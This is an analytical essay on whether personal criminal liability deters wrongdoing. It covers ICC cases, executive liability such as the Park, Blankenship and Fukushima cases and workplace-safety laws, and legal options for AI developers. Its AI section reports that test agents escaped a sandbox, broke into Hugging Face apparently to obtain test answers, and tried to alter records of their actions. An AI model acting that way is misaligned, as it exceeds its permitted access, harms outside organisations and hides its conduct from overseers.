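In Kenya's 2013 election campaign, Uhuru Kenyatta and William Ruto presented the International Criminal Court's charges against them as foreign interference and asked voters to reject it. Kenyatta won 50.07 percent of the vote, only a few thousand votes more than he needed to avoid a run-off, so even a little anger at the court could have made the difference. If it did, the charges helped put a defendant in control of the government whose cooperation the prosecutor needed. OpenGlobalRights' *Lessons from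 Kenya* describes how leaders in office can manipulate a system of justice that depends on states. However, the backlash apparently did not lead to more killing, and the main damage was to the court's credibility.

Governments can also use the court against their enemies. The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Dictators and the ICC* counts 17 arrest warrants between 2002 and 2021 that resulted from dictators referring their own countries to the court. Of those warrants, 94 percent targeted opponents of the government, compared with 25 percent of the court's other 20 warrants. A government that invites investigators in can decide which witnesses they meet and which files they see.

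The threat of trial may make both rebels and governments behave worse. A rebel who could be tried in The Hague if he loses the war has a reason to keep fighting. A president who referred the conflict to the court has less to fear than the treaty suggests, at least while he stays on good terms with the prosecutor. Some of this imbalance may be deserved, since groups such as the Lord's Resistance Army did commit appalling crimes. Kushayb, who fought for Sudan's government, is an exception among those the court has convicted, but the Security Council, not Sudan, referred his case.

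### Trying suspects at home to keep the ICC away

The ICC stays out when a country holds genuine proceedings of its own, so a government threatened with an international trial can respond by promising domestic trials. In *Threats and Commitments*, Bates (2025) studied all 832 agreements about civil conflicts negotiated between 2002 and 2019, nearly 30 percent of them from countries where the ICC was involved. She looked for a specific promise of domestic trials, or at least a refusal to grant amnesty for the worst crimes. Saki, who summarised the study for the American Political Science Association, reports that such promises were about seven times more likely where the ICC was involved. This held both when the court had only opened an examination or investigation and when it had also issued warrants.

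The evidence is weaker than the number of agreements suggests, because one peace process can produce dozens of them and the same negotiators tend to repeat the same promises. The ICC also gets involved where the crimes are worst, and victims there may demand trials whether or not the court is involved. Bates adjusted for other explanations and examined Colombia and Sudan closely to see whether negotiators were thinking about the court.

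The International Criminal Court (ICC) prosecutor had been examining Colombia since 2006. Officials under President Juan Manuel Santos were preparing for the problem this posed by 2010, before talks with the FARC guerrillas became public. In 2012 the government sought a constitutional amendment that would let it suspend cases and sentences. The prosecutor's office replied in a public report that it "would view with concern" any measure designed to shield people from criminal responsibility. The 2016 peace agreement created a special court, and the ICC closed its examination in 2021.

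Colombia is evidence that the threat of trial does not always prevent peace. The ICC did complicate the talks by ruling out an amnesty, as Prorok writes, but the two sides still reached a deal. The court had issued no warrants there, so FARC's leaders, unlike Kony, could still influence whether they would face an international trial.

Bates found that elites in Colombia and Sudan differed in how willing they were to keep their promises. Some politicians probably made these promises for show but later found themselves bound by them. Such promises can also let a government that wants to appear cooperative try its enemies and spare its friends, so it matters who controls the national court.

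### What leniency costs

If fear of prison keeps guilty leaders fighting, an obvious remedy is to offer them shorter sentences. Economists make a related point about "marginal deterrence", the idea that an offender should always have something more to lose. A leader who already expects the ICC's maximum sentence for one massacre has little more to lose by committing another, unless the court treats those who stop more leniently.

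The ICC has few ways to offer this. The Security Council can suspend a case, but only for a year at a time, so a leader has to worry about every renewal. The prosecutor may hold a case back during mediation, a power that Bantekas, in *Peace, Justice or Both?*, considers ambivalent at best. Bates notes that the prosecutor has never shown willingness to negotiate over withdrawing warrants. She cites a 2023 study by Miller, who found that the threat of international punishment can reduce atrocities for a while because fighters hope to bargain with the prosecutor. If so, the restraint depends on a bargain that isn't available, and it should fade as fighters learn this. Alleyne and Morales-Arilla described something similar in Venezuela, where they think leaders stopped hoping that killing less would spare them prosecution.

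Mediators face the same difficulty in current wars. JURIST's *Accountability Is Deferred Rather Than Delivered* (2026) describes how they often need the agreement of the people accused of war crimes.

Leniency also weakens the threat for other rulers. The ruler in the earlier example sees a 5 percent chance that the court will charge him and, if it does, a 40 percent chance of 20 years in prison once he leaves office. If a peace deal cut the sentence to six years, the expected sentence after leaving office would fall from eight years to 2.4 for a leader already charged, removing much of his reason to fight on. For a ruler still considering his first massacre, it would fall from about 21 weeks to six. That reduction is small, but it applies to every ruler who expects a similar deal. IPPR's *The role of the International Criminal Court (ICC) in peace processes* warns that the court will be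 less effective as a deterrent if peace talks consistently take priority over prosecutions.

Leniency weakens deterrence less when it is hard to get. A rule that offers it only to leaders who stop before they are losing, and who then confess, keeps the full threat in place for everyone else. An unconditional amnesty for anyone strong enough to demand one is much worse, because it rewards leaders for building up their forces and refusing to stop. Governments will often be tempted to grant one anyway, because the lives a deal would save this year are easier to see than those a firmer threat might save in another country.

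Colombia chose conditional leniency. Those who fully admit their crimes receive five to eight years of restricted liberty and reparation work outside prison, while those who refuse and are convicted can get up to 20 years in prison. This leniency weakened political support for the deal. Vinjamuri (2017), in *The Distant Promise of a Negotiated Justice*, describes how former president Álvaro Uribe mobilised opposition to it, and voters narrowly rejected it in October 2016. Congress approved a revised version the next month. In September 2025 the special court gave seven former FARC leaders eight-year sentences without prison for a kidnapping policy that had more than 20,000 victims. These sentences are very mild by the ICC's standards, but harsher than the treatment of the M-19 guerrillas, whom Colombia pardoned when they disarmed in 1990.

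## Whether personal criminal liability changes how executives behave

A company executive who faces criminal charges has no army to protect him and rarely has anywhere to run. Police know where he lives, and a court can freeze his accounts and take his passport. Carlos Ghosn, the former chairman of Nissan, escaped trial in Japan in 2019 by hiding in an equipment case, but executives almost never flee this way. The problems with exile and amnesty that complicate cases against warlords therefore rarely arise.

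Executives can also lose their careers, wealth and social standing, often before any verdict. They usually cause harm through neglect. Kony's massacres helped him survive, whereas a factory owner who skips fire drills saves only a little time and money, so a fairly small threat could be enough to stop the owner. The heads of AI companies are much more like factory owners than like Kony in all these respects.

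But executives can hire excellent lawyers, and neglect is hard to prove in a large company. One employee knows about the danger, another controls the budget, and the chief executive can say that nobody told him.

### Fifty-eight studies of corporate crime

*What Works?* (Schell-Busey, Simpson and colleagues, 2016) combined 80 effect sizes from 58 studies of what deters corporate crime. Only combinations of laws, punishment and regulatory policy (such as inspections) consistently reduced offending by both individuals and companies. Regulatory policy alone reduced offending by companies in some analyses but not others, and neither laws nor punishment had a significant effect alone.

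*Corporate Crime Deterrence*, an earlier review by the same team (Simpson, Rorie and colleagues, 2014), averaged correlations from studies that compared people or companies at a single time. In the table of these averages, positive numbers mean less offending, and an asterisk marks results that are statistically significant at the 5 percent level.

| Measure | Offending by individuals | Offending by companies |
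| --- | --- | --- |
| Punishment | 0.03 (11 studies) | 0.08 (10 studies) |
| Regulatory policy | 0.10* (2 studies) | −0.06 (18 studies) |
| Several measures combined | 0.10* (5 studies) | 0.11* (6 studies) |

These effects are small, since a correlation of 0.11 accounts for about 1 percent of the variation in offending. For companies, the combined measures did barely better than punishment alone (0.11 against 0.08), which is too small a difference to conclude that one works and the other doesn't. Five studies of how laws affect companies found an average improvement of only 0.02 standard deviations, which narrowly missed statistical significance.

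Four of the 25 averages in the 2014 review were statistically significant, and chance alone would produce about one. The less rigorous studies tended to find more deterrence, so some of the apparent effect may come from weak methods.

The results for inspections conflict. Eight studies that compared groups of companies found a large average improvement, of 0.87 standard deviations, while the 18 correlations link inspections to slightly worse results. One likely reason is that inspectors visit the worst plants most often, just as the ICC prosecutor investigates the most violent countries. Li and Singleton dealt with this by comparing American workplaces on either side of a cutoff that made an inspection more likely. They estimate that, for every 100 full-time workers, an inspection prevented about 1.6 injuries serious enough to keep people off work or change their duties. This fits the evidence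 from ordinary crime that the risk of being caught matters most.

None of these averages isolates the effect of personal criminal liability. The "punishment" category mixes fines on companies with penalties for individuals, and the offences range from price-fixing to pollution. Members of the team later used their own data to argue that pooling studies is problematic when the subject is so loosely defined (Rorie, Alper and colleagues, 2018, *Using meta-analysis under conditions of definitional ambiguity*).

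### Asking managers what they would do

Researchers also study deterrence by giving managers an invented situation and asking whether they would break the law. In *An Empirical Assessment of Corporate Environmental Crime-Control Strategies*, Simpson, Gibbs and colleagues (2013) collected 237 responses from 161 people, most of them managers. Each response concerned a story in which a manager either ignores an order from an environmental agency or releases a toxic substance into a waterway, exceeding the permitted level by 200 percent. Respondents rated their chance of doing the same from 0 to 10, and 70 percent of the answers were zero.

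Respondents also rated how likely various consequences were and how bad each would be. Each one-step increase in personal legal risk (arrest or a lawsuit) cut the odds of offending by 43 percent, which would lower a manager's chance of offending from 30 percent to about 20 percent. Each one-step increase in informal risk, such as losing a job or colleagues' respect, cut the odds by 51 percent.

Legal threats against managers personally had a stronger and more consistent effect than threats against the firm. That counts against the claim that company fines deter managers as well as personal liability does, though perceptions of the two threats were so closely related that the statistical model couldn't separate their effects.

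The main weakness is that the study randomised the details of the stories but not the respondents' fears. Someone who finds pollution disgusting may refuse to pollute and also expect severe consequences, without the expectation causing the refusal. The study came closest to randomising a threat when it varied whether the company in the story had fired or reprimanded managers for similar conduct. Respondents were more restrained in both cases, but neither effect was statistically significant. The sample may also be unusually law-abiding, because only three of 48 manufacturers agreed to take part (one later withdrew) and about 12 percent of the other people invited logged in to the survey.

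Informal threats seemed to deter managers less when they thought the offence might help their careers. Among managers who saw no career benefit, moving from low to high informal risk cut the predicted chance of offending from 31 to 6 percent. Among those who rated the chance of a career benefit at five out of ten, it fell from 47 to 30 percent. The difference between these two reductions was only marginally significant.

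### The supermarket president and the rats

In 1971 federal inspectors found rats in a Baltimore warehouse belonging to Acme Markets, a supermarket chain with about 36,000 employees. They wrote to its president, John Park, who left the problem to his subordinates. When inspectors returned the next spring, they still found signs of rodents. A jury convicted Park personally, and he paid a fine of $250.

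The Supreme Court upheld his conviction in 1975, relying on its 1943 ruling against Joseph Dotterweich, who ran a small drug company that had shipped mislabelled and adulterated products. Under the resulting "responsible corporate officer" doctrine, prosecutors in food and drug cases don't have to prove that an executive knew about a violation. According to the law firm Skadden (2018), an executive is guilty if he had the "responsibility and authority" to prevent or promptly correct the violation and failed to do so. The law does not require him to do the "objectively impossible".

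The doctrine's main attraction for deterrence is that, unlike under the ICC's test of virtual certainty, an executive in Park's position gains nothing by not asking about a danger.

But prosecutors rarely carry out the threat. They brought few such cases in the three decades after Park's, until executives of Purdue Pharma pleaded guilty in 2007 over the misbranding of OxyContin. According to Insurance Journal's *Healthcare Execs Facing ‘Responsible Corporate Officer’ Strict Liability* (2011), judges later sentenced three former executives of the medical device company Synthes to between five and nine months in prison over an illegal test of bone cement in which three patients died. Austin and Peter DeCoster, whose company sold eggs contaminated with salmonella, got three months each. Corporate Compliance Insights describes this as prison for something they did not know about, although the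 sentencing judge found that they knew or should have known of the risk from unsanitary conditions. Cadwalader's *The Responsible Corporate Officer Doctrine in the Wake of DeCoster* (2017) also says that the Justice Department seldom uses the doctrine to seek prison. With so few cases, any effect on food or drug safety would be very hard to measure.

Another objection is that the doctrine is unfair. *The Trial of Joseph Dotterweich* argues that it is unnecessary when an executive is personally at fault and unjust when he isn't. The objection seems right for long prison terms but much less serious for a $250 fine. It also matters for deterrence, because an executive has less reason to be careful if prosecutors could convict him either way. The defence of impossibility only partly solves this problem.

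### Bankers with their names on the chart

The British government took a different approach after the financial crisis. *Accountability in UK Financial Services* (Hickman and Brener, 2024) describes widespread frustration that so few senior executives had been held personally accountable for the crisis. Under the Senior Managers Regime, which began for banks in March 2016, each top manager has a written statement of his responsibilities. If the bank breaks the rules in his area, regulators can fine or ban him unless he took reasonable steps to prevent it.

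The UK's Senior Managers Regime establishes in advance who will answer for a failure, but it is mostly not criminal law. A separate offence covers senior managers whose decisions cause a bank to fail. It carries up to seven years in prison and requires proof that the manager was aware of the risk and that their conduct fell far below the expected standard. Prosecutors have apparently never used it.

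The evidence that the regime works is mostly opinion. For its 2020 evaluation, the Bank of England interviewed practitioners and surveyed its own supervisors, 140 firms and individual managers. Most firms said that behaviour had improved, but they were answering their own regulator, which may have biased their responses. A better test would be to check whether misconduct fell first in banking, because the regime covered banks before other firms. It was extended to insurers in December 2018 and to the remaining financial firms in December 2019, according to the FCA's *Senior Managers and Certification Regime Banking Stocktake Report*.

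Penalties have been modest. In 2018 regulators fined Jes Staley, the chief executive of Barclays, about £642,000 for trying to identify a whistleblower. They also spent six years investigating former managers of HBOS, a bank that nearly collapsed in 2008, and then took no action, according to Compliance Week's *All Senior Managers and Certification Regime articles*. The HBOS managers' conduct predated the regime, but a banker estimating his own risk would probably find the outcome reassuring.

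IFLR's *PRIMER* notes that managers must be able to show that they are taking reasonable steps. A manager who has to write down why he accepted a risk must at least find out what the risk is, and the document gives investigators something to check. Critics of such rules worry that managers will produce defensive paperwork instead of improving safety, as some surely do. This is more worrying where nobody compares the paperwork with what happens in practice.

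### Laws against deaths at work

The best before-and-after evidence comes from workplace safety. In 2014 Uruguay made it a crime for employers to put workers in serious danger by neglecting safety rules, even if nobody got hurt. *Labor law and workplace injuries* finds that reported injuries fell suddenly by 23 percent after the law, with the largest declines in industry and in primary sectors such as farming. The paper attributes the fall to deterrence rather than actual punishment, because courts convicted only two employers.

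This result is encouraging, but it covers only what was reported. Employers who fear prosecution have a reason to hide accidents as well as to prevent them, and the study's design can't easily separate the two. *Association between the safety climate and occupational injury* notes that many workplaces in South Korea avoid reporting injuries, often to escape punishment. Deaths are a better measure because they are much harder to hide.

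South Korea's Serious Accidents Punishment Act, in force since January 2022, threatens chief executives with at least a year in prison or a large fine if workers die because of poor safety management. The death rate was already falling before the Act. *Challengeable Legislation Against Fatal Occupational Accidents in Republic of Korea* (Kang, 2022) reports that it fell from 15.56 per 100,000 workers in 2000 to 4.31 in 2021, or about 6 percent a year. At that pace, the rate would have dropped another 17 percent by 2024 without the new law, so a before-and-after comparison that ignored the trend would overstate the Act's effect.

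The decline in deaths has been disappointing. The larger workplaces that the Act then covered had 12 fewer deaths in 2023 than the year before, according to Kyunghyang Shinmun. Korea JoongAng Daily's *Uptick in workplace fatalities wrongfoots Lee's 'war on industrial accidents'* reports 457 deaths in the first nine months of 2025, up from 443 a year earlier, even though the Act had covered most smaller firms since 2024. Employers' groups make a similar point about other countries. Asia Business Daily's *South Korea's Punishment of Companies for Industrial Accidents Among the Highest* says deaths in Australia and Canada were falling before those countries toughened their penalties.

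Bizhankook reports that construction firms responded to the Korean law by appointing chief safety officers and building safety systems. But it also quotes a safety engineer who sees no meaningful fall in deaths after accounting for the decline in construction. Some of the firms' activity may have been defensive paperwork, and better systems may also take years to reduce deaths.

Weak punishment may be part of the explanation. Korea Pro's *South Korea’s industrial accident disclosures flag contractor safety risks* (2026) reports that of 39 executives and managers whose convictions became final in the first half of 2026, one went to prison and 36 received suspended sentences. The heaviest sentence so far was 15 years, for the head of the battery maker Aricell, where a fire killed 23 workers in 2024. An appeal court cut it to four years. According to IANS's *Deadly plant fire* (2026), the judges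 cleared him of failing to install an emergency exit on the second floor because the rules did not specifically require one on every floor. They also gave him credit for settling with the families.

But suspended sentences can't fully explain why the Korean law did so little, since Uruguay jailed hardly anyone either. One difference is that the Uruguayan offence covers creating danger, while the Korean one applies only after an accident. The Uruguayan researchers also counted injuries, so both laws may have had about the same small effect on deaths.

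Prosecutors may also blame subordinates. After a tow tractor crushed a mechanic at an Incheon cargo company, judges acquitted the chief executive but convicted the safety manager and a team leader, as Seoul Shinmun reported in *견인차 점검하다 바퀴에 끼여 30대 사망…업체 대표 ‘중처법’ 무죄* (2026). One verdict doesn't prove scapegoating, because the subordinates may have been the ones at fault. By contrast, *The Italian National Surveillance System for Occupational Injuries* examined 273 Supreme Court judgments about construction and found that 51 percent of the defendants were employers and 12 percent managers. However, many Italian builders are small firms whose owner is on site, so these figures may be weak evidence about big corporations.

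Australian states have gone further, with prison terms of up to 25 years for company officers whose negligence kills a worker. Slabe, who led the introduction of such offences as a policy adviser, thinks corporate offences of this kind rarely produce convictions and are meant to change how companies treat risk (*Make AI Companies Criminally Liable for Preventable Harm*, 2026). That aim is reasonable, but people will eventually stop fearing the law if nobody enforces it.

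### Don Blankenship and the 29 miners

On 5 April 2010 an explosion at the Upper Big Branch coal mine in West Virginia killed 29 men. Investigators concluded that burning methane had ignited coal dust that the operator, Massey Energy, had allowed to build up. In December 2015 a federal jury convicted Massey's former chief executive, Don Blankenship, of conspiring to wilfully violate mine safety standards. The judge sentenced him to the maximum of one year in prison and fined him $250,000.

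Prosecutors had to prove that Blankenship agreed to run the mine in a way that broke safety rules, either on purpose or with reckless disregard for them. They did not have to prove that he foresaw the explosion, because they did not charge him with causing it. The case was feasible because the rules were written down and inspectors had cited the mine more than 500 times in 2009. Blankenship received daily reports of the violations. Prosecutors argued that he kept demanding more coal and refused to pay for the miners needed to fix the problems.

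He had also recorded his own telephone calls, and the jury heard some of them. In one, he worried about how a safety official's critical memo would look in court if a miner died. Like the Serbian commanders who moved bodies in Kosovo, he was evidently thinking about legal risk, but he seems to have worried more about the document than about the mine. Fear of liability can make managers want fewer written records. American aviation regulators reduce this problem by waiving penalties for pilots who promptly report their own accidental violations, though the waiver does not cover crimes.

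Blankenship's case also partly answers the objection about scapegoats, because prosecuting subordinates can lead to the boss if prosecutors keep going. Two of his subordinates at Massey did get longer sentences than he did. The mine's security chief got three years for lying to investigators and trying to destroy documents, and a manager from another Massey operation got 42 months. But that manager told the court that the chief executive had been part of the conspiracy.

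The penalties on the company hurt Blankenship much less. He retired at the end of 2010 with a package reportedly worth about $12 million. Another coal company, Alpha Natural Resources, bought Massey the next year and agreed to pay $209 million over the disaster. In theory, shareholders who expect such fines will make managers run safer mines. But a manager who collects his bonuses and leaves before the company is fined has little reason to care about the fine, unless the company can take the money back.

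South Korea is adding company penalties to personal ones. In October 2026 its parliament approved financial penalties of up to 5 percent of operating profit for companies with repeated deaths, as Choi (2026) reports in *'3명 이상 산재사망 영업익 5% 과징금' 국회 통과, 아리셀·안전공업에 적용하면?*. This approach fits the review's modest evidence in favour of combined measures.

### The tsunami that engineers had calculated

The Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant stood about 10 metres above the sea. In 2002 a Japanese government panel estimated a 20 percent chance that a major tsunami earthquake would strike somewhere along the Japan Trench, off the Pacific coast, within 30 years. In 2008 engineers working for the plant's owner, Tokyo Electric, used that assessment to calculate that a wave could reach 15.7 metres. Sakae Muto, a senior executive, asked a civil engineering society to study the risk further and did not order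 new defences in the meantime. On 11 March 2011 a tsunami flooded the plant, and three reactors melted down.

Prosecutors twice declined to charge anyone. A citizens' panel overruled them, and court-appointed lawyers charged Muto and two other former executives with professional negligence causing death. The victims included 44 people, many of them elderly hospital patients, who died after the evacuation. The Tokyo District Court acquitted all three men in 2019. An appeal court upheld the acquittals in 2023, and the Supreme Court made them final in 2025, by which time one of the defendants had died.

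Here the prosecution did have to prove that the executives could have foreseen the disaster itself, a tsunami higher than the 10-metre site, as a realistic possibility. The trial judges thought that only shutting the plant down would have been sure to prevent the accident, and that the executives were obliged to take such a drastic step only if the prediction was well founded. They found the 2002 assessment too uncertain, partly because other experts doubted it and regulators had not required the company to act on it.

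The judges' test is a poor deterrent against rare catastrophes, because the evidence is nearly always uncertain beforehand. It also gives executives a reason to ask for another study, since an open scientific question helps the defence. The judges' position was still reasonable, because if every alarming calculation created a criminal duty to shut down a power plant, executives might stop commissioning calculations.

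Even a much stricter court might not have frightened Muto into acting. The estimated 20 percent risk over 30 years works out to about 3.7 percent over five, and it covered the whole trench, not just the stretch near the plant. If he had expected to stay five more years and faced an even chance of conviction after a disaster, his risk of punishment would have been under 2 percent. By contrast, Blankenship could have faced charges for violating safety standards on any day he ran the mine, even without an explosion.

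The outcomes therefore probably differed more because of the rules than because of how dangerous the two companies were. Massey broke detailed standards that governments had developed over a century of mining deaths. Tokyo Electric had met its regulator's existing requirements for tsunami protection, and no rule obliged it to build for the wave its engineers had calculated.

Shareholders also sued Tokyo Electric's former executives on behalf of the company. In 2022 a Tokyo court found the 2002 assessment reliable enough to act on, thought that watertight doors and rooms could have prevented the disaster, and ordered four of the executives to pay 13.3 trillion yen, then about $97 billion. A higher court reversed the order in 2025. The executives could never have paid more than a tiny fraction of it. Someone with a few million dollars has no more reason to fear an order to pay $97 billion than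 an order to pay $97 million, but he would lose a year of his life to a one-year prison sentence however large the disaster was.

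## What AI developers could be prosecuted for now, and what has been proposed

Because Don Blankenship's mine had broken written safety rules, prosecutors could charge him without blaming him for the explosion. AI companies are subject to few such rules. In 2026, several discovered that their systems had done things for which a person could go to prison.

In July OpenAI was testing AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks with little human direction, on cybersecurity problems. The agents escaped from an isolated test environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, apparently to get the answers to the test. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), about 700 agents attacked the platform over roughly two and a half days and gained access to five customer datasets. The agents also tried to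 delete or alter records of their actions, according to a news report carried by Euronext. Insurance Journal's *Alabama AG Launches Probe Into OpenAI After Hugging Face Breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI noticed the attack only well after it ended.

Anthropic then reviewed its test runs and found three cases in which its models had broken into outside organisations from environments that staff had wrongly believed were sealed. Meta and Google disclosed similar break-ins by their models.

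Hugging Face partnered with OpenAI to repair the damage rather than suing. Slabe considers this rational for a smaller company that depends on the rest of the industry. He also cites an analysis by Mackenzie Arnold and Stephan Llerena, who concluded that the new state AI laws arguably did not require OpenAI to report the attack.

### Why no offence clearly fits

A crime normally requires both a wrongful act and a guilty state of mind, such as intent, knowledge or recklessness. In these break-ins the AI agents committed the act, but an AI is not a legal person, so no court can convict it. The engineers are legal persons, but nothing suggests that any of them wanted to enter Hugging Face's servers.

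The obvious charge is hacking under the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which punishes people who intentionally enter a computer without permission. Even its provision on recklessly causing damage requires the entry to be intentional. *AI Gone Rogue* (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, 2026) treats it as an open question whether a company could be liable under the Act when the intruder is an autonomous agent. American law holds a company responsible for crimes that its employees commit in the course of their work and for its benefit, while English law holds it responsible for crimes committed by its senior managers. An AI is neither an employee nor a senior manager, so there is no guilty mind to attribute to the company.

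This gap exists only for harm that nobody intended. Someone who orders an agent to break into a hospital's computers is as guilty as if he had done it himself.

When somebody dies, recklessness or gross negligence can be enough for a conviction. Just Security's *Artificial Guilt?*, a guide for practising lawyers, describes how courts have applied this to dangerous products. Indiana charged Ford with reckless homicide after three people died in a Pinto whose fuel tank caught fire. Prosecutors argued that executives knew about the defect and saved money by ignoring it, but the jury acquitted the company. After a self-driving car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, prosecutors charged the distracted backup driver but not the company or its engineers.

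Marjorie Knoller kept two huge dogs in a San Francisco apartment building. In about 30 incidents, they were out of control or threatened people and other dogs. She kept walking them unmuzzled until they killed a neighbour, and a jury convicted her of second-degree murder. California's Supreme Court held that the crime required her to be aware that her conduct endangered someone's life, but not to know that death was highly probable.

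AI developers now look more like Knoller than they did before July. OpenAI has conceded that, in hindsight, it could have responded sooner to some early signals, and California alleges that the company told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing. If an agent shut down a hospital's computers next year and a patient died, prosecutors could use those incidents to argue that executives knew the danger. But homicide law applies only after a death, and the hacking statute does not cover a merely reckless intrusion, so neither covers the July attack.

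### Which proceedings threaten a person

Florida's criminal investigation of OpenAI, which is unrelated to the break-ins, began in April 2026 after prosecutors read the conversations between ChatGPT and the man accused of killing two people at Florida State University in 2025. *Attorney General James Uthmeier Launches Criminal Investigation into OpenAI, ChatGPT* (Florida Attorney General's Office, 2026) sets out the theory that anyone who aids, abets or counsels a crime is as guilty as the person who commits it. Uthmeier said that "if ChatGPT were a person, it would be facing charges for murder". Because ChatGPT isn't a person, he has to show that someone else had criminal intent.

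That will be difficult, because accomplices must normally intend to help the crime. Just Security compares two federal cases. Backpage's staff edited prostitution advertisements to get them past the site's own rules, and several of its executives were convicted or pleaded guilty. FedEx kept shipping drugs for online pharmacies despite official warnings, but it gave them the same service as its other customers, and prosecutors dropped the case four days into the trial. On the facts Florida has published, OpenAI's case looks more like FedEx's.

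Executives could still be at risk. Law360's *Fla. Probes OpenAI Over Alleged ChatGPT FSU Shooting Role* (2026) reports that in April Uthmeier was considering charges against the corporation. But his subpoena also demanded charts listing OpenAI's executives and senior managers on three dates, the last being the day of the shooting. By September his office was examining how much executives had known about the chatbot's behaviour and how involved they were, according to WLRN's *Uthmeier wants penalties for corporations with AI chatbots that contribute to crimes* (2026).

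Florida has also brought a civil suit against OpenAI. The Florida Attorney General's Office's *Complaint* (2026) names Sam Altman, the chief executive, and five OpenAI entities as defendants. A federal judge sent the case back to state court in September (Dickerson, 2026, *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*). Later that month Florida asked for an order barring OpenAI and Altman from developing AI models without third-party guardrails (Law360, *Fla. AG Seeks To Put Guardrails On OpenAI's Models*). The suit cannot itself send Altman to prison, but if the court granted the order and he defied it, he could go to jail for contempt. The order would make the threat of jail unusually precise, because it would name him and forbid the conduct before anyone was hurt.

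California's suit over the Hugging Face attack, filed on 16 November, names two OpenAI entities and no individuals. It alleges unfair business practices and a public nuisance, and asks for court-ordered changes, the surrender of profits and $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If the court counted 80 incidents as one violation each, the two defendants would together owe $400,000. It could instead count every misled customer, which would make the total much larger. Public nuisance is also a misdemeanour in California, so the state could in principle have tried a criminal charge, but its attorney general, Rob Bonta, filed a civil suit instead.

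Alabama has subpoenaed OpenAI under its consumer-protection laws. TechSpot reports that Senator Josh Hawley sent Altman 16 questions about the break-in as part of a subcommittee investigation. Knowingly lying to a congressional investigation is a federal crime, so Altman could be prosecuted personally if he did so in his answers.

The European Commission may open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic this month or in January, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*. It can fine a company up to 3 percent of its yearly sales, but no executive faces prison in the planned cases. Even the fines are uncertain, because the EU's AI Act exempts research and lawyers dispute whether it covers these incidents, as Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. The Commission could answer that the companies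 failed to assess the risks of their internal research.

Elon Musk is probably the AI company head in the clearest danger of prosecution, though not for endangering the world. In May, Paris prosecutors opened a criminal investigation of Musk and his social network X over child sexual abuse images, deepfakes and the denial of crimes against humanity by X's chatbot, Grok. *Elon Musk faces criminal probe in France* (Davies, 2026) gives the full list of allegations. Arab News' *French prosecutors seek charges against Elon Musk and X* adds that the prosecutors had told US authorities in March that someone might have orchestrated the deepfake controversy to raise the companies' value. France already had laws against most of this conduct, so prosecutors did not need a new legal theory about AI. Like a leader wanted by the ICC, Musk can lower his risk by avoiding places where he could be arrested.

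An American AI executive is currently probably more likely to go to prison for lying about a danger than for creating one. Fraud statutes carry long sentences, and OpenAI is preparing to sell shares to the public, so lying to investors about safety could be a serious crime. But even fraud is hard to prove. The jury that convicted Blankenship over mine safety acquitted him of deceiving investors about it, which carried a longer sentence.

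### Is risking extinction reckless endangerment?

Many American states have an offence of reckless endangerment, which does not require anyone to be harmed. In the usual version, a person commits it by consciously disregarding a substantial and unjustifiable risk of death or serious injury to someone else, in a way that departs grossly from how a law-abiding person would behave. Several heads of AI companies have said publicly that AI could cause human extinction, so building it recklessly might seem to be illegal already.

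Neither California, where OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters, nor federal law has a general offence of this kind. Florida has a weak one, which punishes exposing someone to injury through culpable negligence with at most 60 days in jail. Slashdot's *Florida Invokes Extinction Fears In Legal Bid To Halt OpenAI Development* (2026) reports that the state's lawyers invoked fears of extinction and called OpenAI's work a "reckless, unacceptably risky product", but they did so in the civil suit rather than a prosecution.

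Where the offence exists, it mostly covers familiar dangers. Firing a gun into the air near houses, or fleeing the police with an unwilling passenger, has killed people before. No AI has caused an extinction, so prosecutors would have to use theory and expert opinion to prove the danger beyond reasonable doubt. Pennsylvania courts have held that pointing an unloaded gun at someone is not enough, because the danger must be real and not just apparent. A defence lawyer could argue that the danger from today's AI systems is also only apparent.

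Prosecutors would find it harder to prove how likely a catastrophe was than to argue that a small chance of one can count as a substantial risk. In 2000, in the case of a skier who killed a man at Vail, Colorado's Supreme Court held that a risk can be substantial even if death is much less likely than not. If training a certain model carried a one-in-1,000 chance of killing everyone, each person on Earth would face a one-in-1,000 risk of death, far higher than the risk to each resident when a man fires a single shot into the air above a town. But a jury would have to accept that number, and if one qualified expert says one in ten and another says practically zero, there is reasonable doubt. The Fukushima executives benefited from the same kind of disagreement about tsunamis, even though geologists have studied tsunamis for generations.

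American judges have been reluctant in civil cases too. In 2008 two men asked a federal court in Hawaii to stop US involvement in the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator that they feared might destroy the planet. They lost, and the appeal court held that a speculative fear of future harm gave them no right to sue. Without such a rule, anyone with a frightening theory could sue to stop any new technology, and in a criminal case someone could go to prison because of a mistaken theory.

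But the collider's physicists had published studies concluding that it was safe, whereas AI executives have themselves warned of disaster. Their warnings make it unusually easy to prove that they were aware of a risk, but prosecutors would still have to show that a particular training run created one and that it was unjustifiable. The executives would point to the technology's benefits, to governments that encourage the work and to rivals doing the same thing. A whole industry can be reckless, but a judge would hesitate to be the first to rule that one is in a criminal trial.

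Canada can punish people for some kinds of dangerous conduct even when nobody is harmed. In 1993 its Supreme Court upheld a man's conviction for committing a common nuisance that endangered the public. He had donated blood knowing that he had HIV, but screening caught the donation and nobody was infected. The case is closer to AI than a car chase is, although doctors already knew that infected blood could kill.

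### Four ways to write the offence

| Proposal | What the prosecution would have to prove | Must harm occur? | Who could be punished |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Slabe's failure-to-prevent offence | An AI system caused harm above a set threshold, and the company developed and deployed it | Yes | The company |
| Diamantis's attribution rule | An AI that the company controlled and benefited from did what would be a crime if an employee did it | Depends on the crime | The company |
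| An endangerment offence for AI | Someone ran a dangerous system without a required safeguard | No | Individuals, companies or both |
| McKinnon's postericide | Someone intentionally or recklessly did something fit to cause human extinction | No | Individuals |

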